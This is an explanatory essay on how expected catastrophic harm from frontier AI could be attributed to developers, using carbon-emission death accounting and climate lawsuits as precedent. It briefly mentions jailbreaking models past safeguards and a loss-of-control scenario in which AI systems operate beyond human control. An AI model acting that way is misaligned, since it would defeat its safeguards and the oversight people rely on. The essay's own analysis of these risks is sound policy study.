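# Attributing expected catastrophic harm from frontier AI to its developers

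## What it means to attribute expected harm to a developer

Attributing expected catastrophic harm to a frontier AI developer means multiplying the harm from each possible catastrophe by its probability, adding up the results, and assigning a stated share of the total to that developer. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their models could contribute to a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack or the loss of human control over an AI system. No such catastrophe has happened, and one may never happen. If one does, several companies and perhaps a government or a terrorist will have contributed to it.

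Attributing expected harm to a developer combines two older practices. Risk analysts quantify accidents that have not happened, and courts and moral philosophers divide up the blame for harms that have already occurred. Much of the difficulty comes from combining these practices, which are not fully compatible.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm. If an activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1 million people and otherwise kills nobody, its expected harm is 1,000 deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), mathematicians have calculated expectations of this kind since the 17th century. Analysts began calling the result "risk" only after the Reactor Safety Study, an influential American study of nuclear accidents, used the word that way in 1975. Expected harm is now the standard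 technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines.

The figure of 1,000 deaths is an average, weighted by probability, of a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody dies and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a million people do. It is not a forecast, because exactly 1,000 deaths is not a possible outcome, and nobody could name 1,000 particular victims. An activity certain to kill 1,000 people has the same expected harm, but many thoughtful people would refuse to treat the two alike.

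The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected harm is 0.001 deaths in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone who counts only expected deaths must choose the second. A cautious person might reasonably choose the first, accepting double the expected deaths to avoid the larger disaster. Expected harm also leaves out intention. Someone who throws a brick off a building at a passer-by and someone who throws one without looking may create similar risks, yet few people would judge them the same. Measuring AI risk by expected harm is therefore a contestable value judgement.

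Expected harm also differs from a tally of what has gone wrong so far. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* describes the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses since November 2020. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, but it adds nothing to such a database unless the deaths occur.

Harms are hard to attribute to anyone when they are diffuse, delayed or uncertain. The harm from driving is diffuse, since every driver in a town adds a minuscule amount to each resident's chance of dying, and no resident could sensibly demand that all of them stop. The harm from smoking is delayed, since the disease arrives years after the cigarettes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates uncertainty with a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy load. If the people in charge decide not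 to reinforce the bridge, send the load across, and the bridge holds, a view that looks only at what happened implies that they decided correctly, but most people disagree. Attributing expected harm depends on taking that disagreement seriously, because it holds people responsible for the risk they created, whether or not harm followed.

An AI catastrophe would probably meet all three conditions. Deaths from carbon emissions also meet them, so carbon accounting is the closest precedent.

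### Causing, being responsible and being liable

"The developer is responsible" can mean several things, and people switch between these meanings when they argue about AI. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish them in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, building on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causation is the first requirement and the easiest to meet. Under the test they adopt, a company's conduct is a cause of an event if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed to produce the event. It need not be the only cause or the main one. If a terrorist follows a model's instructions to make a pathogen, and the plan as carried out depended on those instructions, the developer is a cause. The terrorist is also a cause, and perhaps the firm that sold the laboratory equipment is too.

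To be morally responsible, the company must also have been able to choose otherwise and in a position to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people can expect from one another.

To establish legal liability for negligence, the main route to compensation in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm lay within the duty's scope. Liability also requires actual harm. Porter and colleagues treat it as backward-looking, arising only once someone has suffered. Both blame and liability require causation, but causation alone is not enough to establish either.

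A developer can be a cause of harm without being legally liable for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how a developer might argue that a user broke the legal chain of causation by jailbreaking its model, meaning that the user tricked the model into bypassing its safeguards. The paper would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that companies could not use it to excuse weak safeguards. Even if a court accepted the defence, the model's output would remain a necessary part of what happened, and the developer would still be a cause in Porter and colleagues' sense.

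Before a catastrophe happens, a developer can't have caused it, but its conduct can make it more likely. The developer's causal contribution is how much higher expected harm is than it would have been if the developer had behaved differently. This amount doesn't measure blame, because a careful company with a very capable model could contribute more expected harm than a reckless one whose model can do little.

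Moral responsibility can also be forward-looking. Douglas et al. (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, hold that whoever makes the decisions about an AI system is ethically responsible for the risks those decisions impose on other people. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, but for nearly every risk they also assigned it to governments, regulators and standards bodies. That is a sensible answer to who ought to act, but it can't be used directly in a calculation, because parties who share "primary" responsibility must still be given numerical shares that add up to the total.

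### Frontier AI and the routes to catastrophe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text or operating a computer, unlike older systems, which specialised in one. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies are at the frontier, though where the frontier begins is less settled.

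California's SB 53, a September 2025 law whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold, on the grounds that the boundary shifts with technical progress and with the tools and permissions people give a model.

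If a law uses a computing power threshold, a company can work out before training whether the law will apply to it. But a model's danger doesn't always match the computing power used to train it. California's legislators acknowledged in their law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. A capability test would catch such models but would lead to an argument over every borderline case. The choice between the two tests matters for attribution because it determines which developers can be assigned a share of the expected harm.

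SB 53 names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the main dangers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes each of them:

- In biological misuse, someone who lacks the expertise to make a weapon gets details of pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions from a model.
- In cyber misuse, criminals or state-backed attackers use AI to find weaknesses in software and write the code that exploits them.
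- In loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people have no clear way to regain it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds two less direct sources of danger: a competitive race that pushes companies to release unsafe systems, and organisational failures such as the leak or theft of a model. These are better understood as making the three routes more likely than as further routes. Harm from the race is hard to attribute to a single developer, since a race involves at least two companies.

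### The formula and the choices inside it

For a developer *d*, the general formula is

$$E_d = \sum_s p_s \times h_s \times w_{d,s}$$

Here *s* runs over the scenarios, *p* is the probability of a scenario within some stated period, *h* is the harm if it occurs, and *w* is the developer's share, a number between 0 and 1. The scenarios must not overlap, so if an AI system outside human control released a pathogen, the deaths would be counted in only one row. The factors *p* and *h* come from ordinary risk analysis, which Kaplan and Garrick described in 1981 in terms of scenarios, probabilities and consequences, according to EncycloReader. The factor *w* is added to attribute part of the expected harm to the developer.

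The following inputs are invented and serve only to show the mechanics.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths if it occurs | Expected deaths | Developer's share | Attributed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Loss of control | 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Total | | | 11,020 | | 1,205 |

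The least likely scenario supplies most of the total. If its probability were 1 in a million, the developer's figure would fall to 305; if it were 1 in 10,000, the figure would rise to 10,205. Nobody can observe which probability is right. This pattern follows from the numbers in the table. But in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Weil (2024) believes that most of the actual expected harm from AI also lies in the truly catastrophic scenarios.

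Each symbol depends on a decision that the notation doesn't show. The first is which harms to count. SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a threshold of more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is 20,000 times higher in lives. An analyst must also decide whether to subtract benefits and what to exclude. The World Internet Conference excluded military uses, and SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so an analyst who used either definition would omit much of the harm a government might do with AI.

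Attributing expected harm also requires a baseline, which is the world without the developer's conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety policy, which sets its risk thresholds by how far a frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a strict reading, if five companies sell equally dangerous models, none of them uniquely enables anything, and all five can report a contribution of zero. California's SB 53 closes that gap. It excuses a model for giving out public information only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable model of the kind these companies sell), so a developer cannot use a rival's equally dangerous chatbot as an excuse.

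Calculating expected harm also requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a mechanical part from a long service record, but for a new kind of component they rely on experts' guesses. The situation with AI is roughly the same, except that a catastrophe may leave nobody to correct the guess.

The share rule determines how to divide a risk that several parties produce together. An intuitive rule measures how much the risk would change if one company disappeared, but this can give every company a tiny share of a very large risk, for the same reason that "uniquely enable" can. Other rules make the shares add up to the whole risk, but whoever uses one has to justify how it divides that risk.

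Two further choices are not in the formula. One is how to handle disagreement about the probabilities, since informed people's estimates differ by large factors. An analyst can average the estimates, report the whole range, or give extra weight to the most worried people. The other choice is what the result will be used for, and it should be made first because it settles several of the others.

### Who needs the figure

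A court hearing a negligence claim may need the expected harm of a single decision, such as releasing a model without a particular safeguard. Some scholars define negligence as taking a foreseeable risk whose probability times loss exceeds the expected benefit, though *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that others dispute this. A court using this definition would compare the decision's expected harm with its expected benefit, and would have little use for the company's share of worldwide AI risk.

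Insurers care about what they might have to pay, which the policy limit caps. Once losses pass that limit, further deaths cost the insurer nothing, so a company could have a modest insurable risk and an enormous expected harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but it calls catastrophic risks "another story".

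Regulators often don't need to know a developer's share of the total expected harm. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. An official who reads a summary wants to know whether the risk is tolerable, and a company that accounts for a tenth of an intolerable risk is still a problem.

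For investors, "risk" means risk to their investment, which can include a rival's accident. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus about "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI". The harm such an accident did to strangers would affect shareholders' investment only through lawsuits, regulation and lost business.

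For an employee deciding whether to stay, the baseline is what would happen if she left. If an equally skilled engineer would replace her right away, her departure may change expected harm very little, even if the company's total expected harm is large. She may still think it wrong to take part, which the formula does not account for.

Critics usually want to count all the harm that a company's models could do, without deducting benefits or allowing for what competitors would have built anyway. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), a paper for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, calls for strict liability, or liability without proof of carelessness, for companies whose most powerful systems cause a catastrophe. The company will prefer to quote its marginal contribution to harm, net of benefits. Both sides may calculate correctly and still differ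 by a factor of a thousand, because they are measuring different quantities.

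## How deaths from carbon emissions are counted and assigned to companies

Researchers have calculated the harm from one tonne of carbon dioxide, from one gas field and from one oil company's entire history of emissions. Each calculation assigns a single source part of a harm that spreads across the world and over decades. Analysts of AI risk would like to do the same for AI developers. Carbon is the easier case, but the results still vary greatly depending on what researchers count.

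### Deaths per tonne

The mortality cost of carbon is the expected number of deaths that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will cause. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) introduced the term and estimated that a tonne emitted in 2020 causes 0.000226 deaths by 2100. That is one death per 4,434 tonnes, which is roughly what three and a half Americans emit over their lifetimes.

Bressler started from DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model linking the world economy to the climate. In DICE, economic activity produces emissions, emissions raise the global temperature, and higher temperatures reduce economic output. Economists use such models to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage in money from one more tonne of emissions. Bressler estimated that deaths made up less than 5% of that damage in the 2016 version of DICE, so he added a population with births and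 deaths, and a function that raises the death rate as the world warms.

To build the function he surveyed 100 studies of climate and mortality and kept three, by the World Health Organization, by a research group called the Climate Impact Lab, and by a team publishing in *Lancet Planetary Health*. He gave them equal weight and fitted a curve through their projections:

$$\delta(T) = \beta_1 T + \beta_2 T^2$$

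Here *T* is warming since pre-industrial times and *δ* is the proportional rise in the death rate. DICE's baseline scenario reaches 4.1 °C of warming in 2100, which would raise the death rate by 3.8% according to the curve.

Bressler then added a small pulse of extra emissions in 2020 and followed its effects year by year:

$$\text{MCC} = \sum_{t=2020}^{2100} \frac{\partial \delta(T_t)}{\partial T_t} \times \frac{\partial T_t}{\partial E_{2020}} \times L_t d_t$$

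The first term is how steeply the death rate rises with a little more warming. The middle term is the extra warming in year *t* from one more tonne emitted in 2020. The last term, population times the ordinary death rate, is the number of people who would die that year without climate change. Multiplying the three terms gives the extra deaths in that year, and adding up the years gives the mortality cost.

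The result depends heavily on how steep the curve is. A million extra tonnes emitted in 2020 cause 5 deaths from 2046 to 2050, when the baseline world is 2 °C above pre-industrial levels, and 40 deaths from 2096 to 2100, when it is 4 °C above. They cause 226 deaths over the whole period.

If countries cut emissions fast enough to hold warming to 2.4 °C, a tonne emitted in 2020 causes less than half as many deaths as it otherwise would, or one per 9,318 tonnes. The expected harm of the same act can therefore depend heavily on what other people do afterwards, and an analyst attributing deaths to an emitter must first assume what those other people will do.

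### The range and the omissions

Bressler's estimates run from −0.000171 to 0.000678 deaths per tonne. The high end is one death per 1,475 tonnes. At the low end, an extra tonne saves lives, because warming prevents more deaths from cold than it causes from heat.

Bressler's range is not a confidence interval, because the studies behind it reported uncertainty in different ways. The Climate Impact Lab gave 10th and 90th percentiles, the *Lancet Planetary Health* team gave wider ones, and the World Health Organization gave only a "highest" and a "lowest" estimate with no probability attached. Bressler could say only that the ends of his range lie somewhere outside the 10th and 90th percentiles, so nobody can work out from it how likely the true figure is to be negative.

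Bressler's choice among his three sources matters less than what he leaves out. Without the *Lancet Planetary Health* study, the central figure rises to 0.000271, and without the World Health Organization's, it rises to 0.000238. The function covers only deaths from heat and cold. It omits infectious disease, war, hunger and flooding, mostly because Bressler found too few global projections that met his criteria. The World Health Organization had projected deaths from malaria, diarrhoea and undernutrition, but he excluded them so that readers could tell where the deaths in his total came from. The count also stops in 2100, although much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Bressler thinks the missing causes of death probably make his figure too low.

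Adaptation, by contrast, reduces the number of deaths. People buy air conditioning as they get richer, and cities that often have heatwaves learn to cope with them. Under high emissions, allowing for both effects lowers the projected extra deaths in 2100 from 221 to 73 per 100,000 people. The Climate Impact Lab's estimate includes adaptation, so Bressler's curve partly reflects it.

The lab published its main result in dollars. According to Bressler, it valued the deaths from one more tonne at $38.10 on a high-emissions path, while his own social cost of carbon was $258, most of it from deaths. Much of the gap comes from how each valued a life. The lab counted the years of life lost and gave a year of life a higher value in rich regions than in poor ones. When its researchers valued all lives equally instead, the $38.10 became $149, with no change to the climate model or the number of deaths.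 *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (Bressler and Heal, 2022) therefore recommends reporting deaths first and converting them to money afterwards, so that readers can see where the value judgements come in.

An older rule of thumb, based on a much rougher calculation, gives a similar rate. In 2019 the psychologist Richard Parncutt proposed that burning 1,000 tonnes of carbon causes one future death. He reasoned that burning a trillion tonnes would warm the world by about 2 °C, and that this much warming would eventually kill about a billion people, mostly in poor countries. Bressler's rate is in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so Parncutt's rule amounts to about one death per 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

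The two rates are surprisingly close, but they don't confirm each other, because Parncutt was working to the nearest power of ten and counted famine and other causes that Bressler left out. Parncutt's total of a billion deaths is also about twelve times the 83 million that Bressler projects by 2100 in a much hotter world. The 1,000-tonne rule is useful for conveying scale, but Bressler's figure is the better one to debate because its derivation can be traced.

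### One gas field

Multiplying a rate per tonne by a project's emissions gives a figure for that project. *Quantifying the regional to global climate impacts of individual fossil fuel projects* (Abram, Maher and colleagues, 2025) does this for Scarborough, a gas field that the energy company Woodside is developing off north-western Australia. Woodside expected production to start in 2026 and last 31 years. Abram and colleagues used the company's documents to estimate the project's lifetime emissions at 876 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

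They converted tonnes to warming with a figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the world by 0.45 °C. For Scarborough, in millions of tonnes, that gives

$$876 \times \frac{0.45}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00039\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

The IPCC's likely range for the conversion, 0.27 to 0.63 °C, gives 0.00024 to 0.00055 °C.

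No instrument could detect a change that small, so the calculation relies on the nearly linear relationship between cumulative emissions and warming, which climate scientists find in both the historical record and their models. Scientists know of no minimum amount of emissions below which this relationship stops holding, so Abram and colleagues used it to estimate the effect of one project, as others had done for single countries.

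The study estimated deaths from warming using projections of heat and cold deaths from 854 European cities. It fitted a curve to the cumulative deaths between 2015 and 2099 at 1.5, 2 and 3 °C of warming, then compared the deaths at 1.5 °C with those at 1.50039 °C. The difference was 484 heat deaths in Europe, with a likely range of 88 to 1,324. Dividing 484 by the extra 0.00039 °C gives the slope used, about 1.2 million heat deaths per degree.

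Warmer winters also prevent some deaths in Europe. When Abram and colleagues subtract these, their estimate for the gas field falls from 484 deaths to 118. The range is −161 to 851, so the field could reduce European deaths overall.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Heat deaths are most common in southern Europe, while the reduction in cold deaths is mainly in the north. Subtracting the avoided cold deaths from the heat deaths is reasonable for a health ministry that wants to know the total effect on mortality. It is harder to defend to someone in Seville whose mother died in a heatwave, because Woodside can't compensate for her death with a longer life for a stranger in Stockholm. Choosing between gross and net harm is a value judgement, as it is for AI.

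The death projections assume no further adaptation, which tends to raise the count. They also cover only Europe, because Abram and colleagues couldn't find comparable data for many of the hotter and poorer countries that warming will hurt more. Applying Bressler's rate to 876 million tonnes gives about 198,000 deaths worldwide, or about 94,000 on his cooler path. This is only a rough check, because his rate is for tonnes emitted in 2020 and Scarborough's will be emitted over the following decades. But it suggests that counting only Europe leaves out far more deaths than assuming no adaptation adds.

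According to Abram and colleagues, Woodside's proposal had called the emissions "negligible" in the context of global concentrations and said that nobody could link them to any particular climate impact. Developers of other Australian gas fields made similar claims. If they are all right, many negligible projects together cause a large harm for which none of them is responsible. The study is a good answer to this argument because a small share of a very large harm can still be hundreds of deaths.

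Woodside also claimed that its gas would reduce global emissions by displacing dirtier fuels. This is a much better objection, and Abram and colleagues did not model that displacement.

### One company's whole history

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated past economic losses rather than future deaths. They calculated how much richer the world would have been between 1991 and 2020 without the extreme heat that each large fossil fuel company's emissions caused.

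The emissions data came from the Carbon Majors database, which reconstructs companies' emissions from public production records, in some cases over more than a century. For example, it attributes 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon to Chevron between 1920 and 2020, and 16.6 billion to Saudi Aramco.

The method is a leave-one-out simulation. Callahan and Mankin ran a climate model with all historical emissions, ran it again with one company's emissions removed, and compared the two worlds. Each comparison took three steps:

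1. **From emissions to global warming.** A simplified climate model called FaIR converted emissions into global temperature. They ran it with 1,001 different settings to reflect uncertainty about how the carbon cycle and the climate respond. Chevron's emissions accounted for about 0.025 °C of the warming in 2020.
2. **From global warming to local heat.** Using 80 simulations from larger climate models, they estimated how much the five hottest days of the year warm in each province or state for each degree of global warming.
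3. **From local heat to lost income.** They applied a statistical relationship between those five days and economic growth, which they had estimated from regional data for 1979 to 2016. Tropical regions lose more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree on those days, while temperate regions lose or gain little. Growth rebounds within two or three years, and they allowed for that too.

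They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, drawing different values for the uncertain parts each time. The average loss for Chevron was $1.98 trillion in 2020 dollars, and 90% of the results fell between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion. The average for all 111 companies together was $28 trillion, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion.

The Scarborough method provides an easy check on the warming step. Chevron's 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon are about 52 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, that is 0.023 °C of warming. Callahan and Mankin's quite different calculation, which also includes methane, gives nearly the same result, 0.025 °C. Most of the room for disagreement is in how that warming affected people.

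The uncertainty grows as the question gets narrower. For the American heatwave of 2012, Callahan and Mankin attributed $28.8 billion of losses to Chevron, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the Russian heatwave of 2010, the average loss was $2.8 billion, but the range was from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. Courts tend to ask about a specific injury in a specific place, and the method is weakest on such questions.

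### Whether the companies' figures add up

Leave-one-out figures may not add up to the total harm. Suppose harm equals the square of emissions and two companies emit one unit each. Total harm is 2², or 4. Removing either company's emissions would reduce harm to 1, so each company's leave-one-out figure is 3. The two figures add up to 6, which is more than the total harm.

A rate per tonne has the same defect. In this example, the next small addition to emissions does harm at a rate of 4 per unit, and applying that rate to both units gives 8, twice the real total. Bressler's mortality curve also bends upwards. His figure is right for a decision about a few more tonnes, but it would mislead anyone who multiplied it by all the world's emissions.

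Callahan and Mankin warn that a company's share of warming need not equal its share of the damage, because non-linearities arise at every stage between emissions and harm. Aramco emitted about 17% more carbon dioxide than Chevron, but its attributed losses, at $2.05 trillion, are less than 4% higher, partly because much of Aramco's output was recent and had fewer years to cause warming during the period they studied.

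In practice, the losses attributed to the five largest emitters one at a time add up to $9.39 trillion, close to the roughly $9 trillion Callahan and Mankin found when they removed all five at once. Rounding alone could explain the difference. They also tested hypothetical emitters of various sizes and found that losses rose almost in a straight line, by $834 billion for each additional percentage point of global emissions since 1850. Over this range of past warming, then, the order in which companies are removed hardly matters. The problem of how to divide a jointly produced harm almost disappears here, but it would return over the hotter part of Bressler's curve.

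Other choices, such as the start date, change the figures far more. For an emitter responsible for 5% of global emissions, the attributed losses are $4.2 trillion if the count starts in 1850. They fall to $3.3 trillion if it starts in 1977, the year of the first successful projection of global warming that researchers have traced to ExxonMobil, and to $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around when scientists reached a consensus. The physics of the emissions is the same in all three cases. The argument for a later start date is that companies shouldn't pay for harm they could not have foreseen, and Callahan and Mankin leave that decision to lawyers, judges and juries.

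### Who answers for the fuel that customers burn

Most of the carbon dioxide in these studies came from customers burning the companies' fuel. The Carbon Majors database counts these as "scope 3" emissions, alongside "scope 1" emissions from a company's own production. At Scarborough, nearly nine-tenths of the expected emissions come from customers.

Callahan and Mankin count emissions from both producing fuel and burning it, without arguing for this at length. There is a decent case for doing so, because the producers sold the fuel to be burned and a few dozen companies are easier to sue than a billion drivers. But the drivers, airlines and power stations also caused the emissions. If one study assigns a tonne to Chevron as the producer and another assigns it to an American motorist as part of her lifetime emissions, both may be right, but adding their results together would count that tonne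 twice. Bressler's estimate that the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans cause one death therefore partly overlaps with the $1.98 trillion in losses that Callahan and Mankin attribute to Chevron.

If someone else uses a developer's model to make a weapon, assigning all of the harm to the developer is like counting a company's scope 3 emissions. This may be a sensible convention, provided that nobody also assigns all of the harm to the user or to the cloud company that supplied the computers.

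### What the companies object to

Soon after the study appeared, Theodore Boutrous, a lawyer for Chevron, told Insurance Journal that attributing particular climate and weather events to any specific company was scientifically impossible. This is the weakest of the objections. Friederike Otto, who co-founded the research group World Weather Attribution, called the methods transparent and well tested. The wide ranges for single heatwaves show that some attributions are uncertain, but Boutrous would need to find a fault in the calculation to show that all of them are impossible.

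Gazprom, the Russian gas company, complained more specifically that the database counts as burned the part of its gas that becomes fertiliser, plastic or solvent. If so, the company's total is too high, and someone with better records could correct it. This kind of dispute is a sign of a fairly sound method, since both sides know what evidence would settle it.

Gazprom also made a more fundamental argument: "If Gazprom didn't supply gas, energy importers would burn coal." Callahan and Mankin's simulations remove a company's emissions but leave everything else unchanged, including the oil and gas trade. In reality, if a company didn't exist, its customers would still need energy, and rivals would sell it to them.

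This effect could be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals would have replaced nine-tenths of Chevron's fuel with equally dirty fuel. Without Chevron, the world's losses would then have been only about $200 billion lower, instead of $1.98 trillion lower. If the same were true of every other oil company, most of the $28 trillion would be assigned to no company. The "uniquely enable" test for AI models has the same flaw.

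Callahan and Mankin partly answer this objection by pointing out that the removed emissions could represent a company that kept selling fuel but prevented or cleaned up the resulting emissions, just as well as a company that never existed. No rival would then have stepped in, so their figures are sound on that baseline. The figures measure the effect of the emissions, which a court considering compensation can fairly ask about. An investor or an activist can't use them to learn what would have happened if Chevron had shut down in 1950.

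The study also leaves out what people gained from the energy. Callahan and Mankin acknowledge that fossil fuels brought immense prosperity, but reply that the companies have already been well paid for it. They compare the companies to a drug manufacturer, which has to warn patients of side effects even if its medicine does a lot of good. The comparison works well for a claim that the companies concealed dangers, but it doesn't show that the harm exceeded the benefit.

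### How courts and legislatures have responded

Calculations of this kind have seldom decided lawsuits against large emitters. When the study came out in spring 2025, Insurance Journal reported that no climate lawsuit anywhere had yet resulted in liability damages against a large emitter, though more cases were reaching the stage where courts examine the facts.

A German court has come closest to ruling on a company's numerical share. In *Lliuya v. RWE*, the Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the German power company RWE in 2015 because a swollen glacial lake threatened to flood his home in Huaraz. He asked RWE to pay for about half a percent of the flood defences, which was its estimated share of historical industrial emissions. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim in May 2025 because it found that the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years was only about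 1%. But the judges accepted that German civil law could in principle make a large emitter pay its share of preventing climate damage abroad.

The case matters for AI because Lliuya had not yet suffered the flood. He asked a company to pay for part of a risk, and the court was willing to consider that claim. He lost because the probability of harm to his single property was too small.

In the United States the main dispute is over which law applies. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018 over the local costs of climate change, accusing them of misleading the public about the dangers of their products. In May 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead. The companies appealed, and the US Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026.

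The companies say federal law, including the Clean Air Act, prevents a state from penalising emissions from around the world. Boulder says it is bringing an ordinary claim about deception and local injury, and is not trying to regulate anyone's emissions. According to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County*, the outcome depends largely on which description the justices accept, because the Court's earlier decisions limit how far a state can apply its own law to pollution from elsewhere. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly cited four such decisions against Boulder.

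Several outcomes would still let the case proceed. Some justices doubted whether the Court should be reviewing it before a trial at all. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn, so the remaining eight could also split evenly, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. Aspen Public Radio's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026) expects no decision until spring 2027. After eight years, no jury has heard any evidence about how much harm ExxonMobil or Suncor did. More than 30 similar suits are waiting on the result, according to Woodruff, in *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*

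Legislators have been more receptive. Vermont in 2024, and then New York, passed "climate superfund" laws that would charge large fossil fuel companies, based on their past emissions, for part of the cost of repairing and protecting infrastructure. Mankin gave the Vermont legislature a draft of the carbon majors study as part of his testimony, according to Insurance Journal. A legislature can choose a start date, a list of companies and a rule for dividing the costs, so it doesn't have to prove that a particular company caused a particular flood.

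The laws are also being challenged. More than 20 states sued in February 2025 to block New York's, and Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) notes that a broad ruling against Boulder could damage both. So far, better attribution has helped persuade legislators that companies should pay, but it has not led any court to make a company pay. Otto thinks a lack of scientific evidence was never the reason the lawsuits have not succeeded, and the Boulder case supports her view.

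### What carbon has that AI lacks

Carbon accounting works because it meets four conditions, and AI meets at most one of them.

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Chevron warms the world as much as a tonne emitted by Gazprom at the same time. Tonnes are therefore a common unit for comparing companies' emissions. AI has no such unit. Computing power wouldn't work, because of two models trained with the same amount, one might refuse to help with a pathogen while the other gave full instructions. Counting users or revenue would have the same problem.

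Attributing harm to companies requires a ledger of what each one did. Production records let researchers reconstruct what an oil company sold in 1930. A similar ledger is feasible for AI, and developers come closer to meeting this condition than any of the others. They know how much computing power they used, which models they released and what safeguards they added, and governments could require them to publish all of it. However, the ledger would list only activities, and there is no agreed rate for converting an activity into harm.

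Scientists have measured how temperature responds to emissions, and economists have measured how deaths and incomes respond to temperature. They could do this because hot and cool years have both occurred many times in many places. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Researchers log smaller incidents, but nobody has shown that the number of these predicts the chance of a very large one, which may have quite different causes.

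**Harm from carbon is nearly proportional to emissions.** A tiny amount of warming does a tiny amount of additional harm, which makes the Scarborough calculation possible. Callahan and Mankin's totals add up for much the same reason. An engineered pandemic, however, either starts or doesn't. One model's release might make the difference, or ten releases might add nothing because the attackers still couldn't grow the pathogen. The *probability* of a pandemic could still rise smoothly as more capable models came out, which would make a developer's share easier to define, but this is an assumption, while the nearly proportional effect of carbon is a research finding.

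The hardest missing piece to replace is an estimate of deaths per unit. Governments could create a ledger by law, and analysts could agree on an imperfect unit, as they have agreed to treat methane as a multiple of carbon dioxide. But there is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate from, so the AI counterpart of 0.000226 deaths per tonne has to come from models and expert judgement.

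## Deciding which harms count and whether a risk alone can be charged

A frontier AI developer might put billions of lives at risk for decades and never kill anyone, whereas carbon emissions do kill people, even if nobody can name the victims. Before estimating the odds of a catastrophe, an analyst therefore has to decide whether the developer should answer for the risk itself, and then which harms and benefits to count. These decisions depend on values, and they can change the final figure more than any forecast does.

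### A risk that harms nobody

Suppose a man enters a stranger's bedroom while she sleeps, loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at her head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, he leaves, and she never finds out. The expected harm was one-sixth of a death, although the actual harm was zero.

One reason to hold him to account comes from moral luck, which is the way our judgements of people depend on things they don't control. Imagine a second man who does the same to another sleeper and kills her. The two men made the same choice on the same evidence, and the bullet's position was the only difference. If luck shouldn't decide who has done wrong, then either both men did wrong or neither did, and since nobody would excuse the killer, both did. This argument is convincing about blame, but it doesn't show that the two men owe the same compensation. The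 killer owes something to his victim's family, while the other man has caused no loss to make up for.

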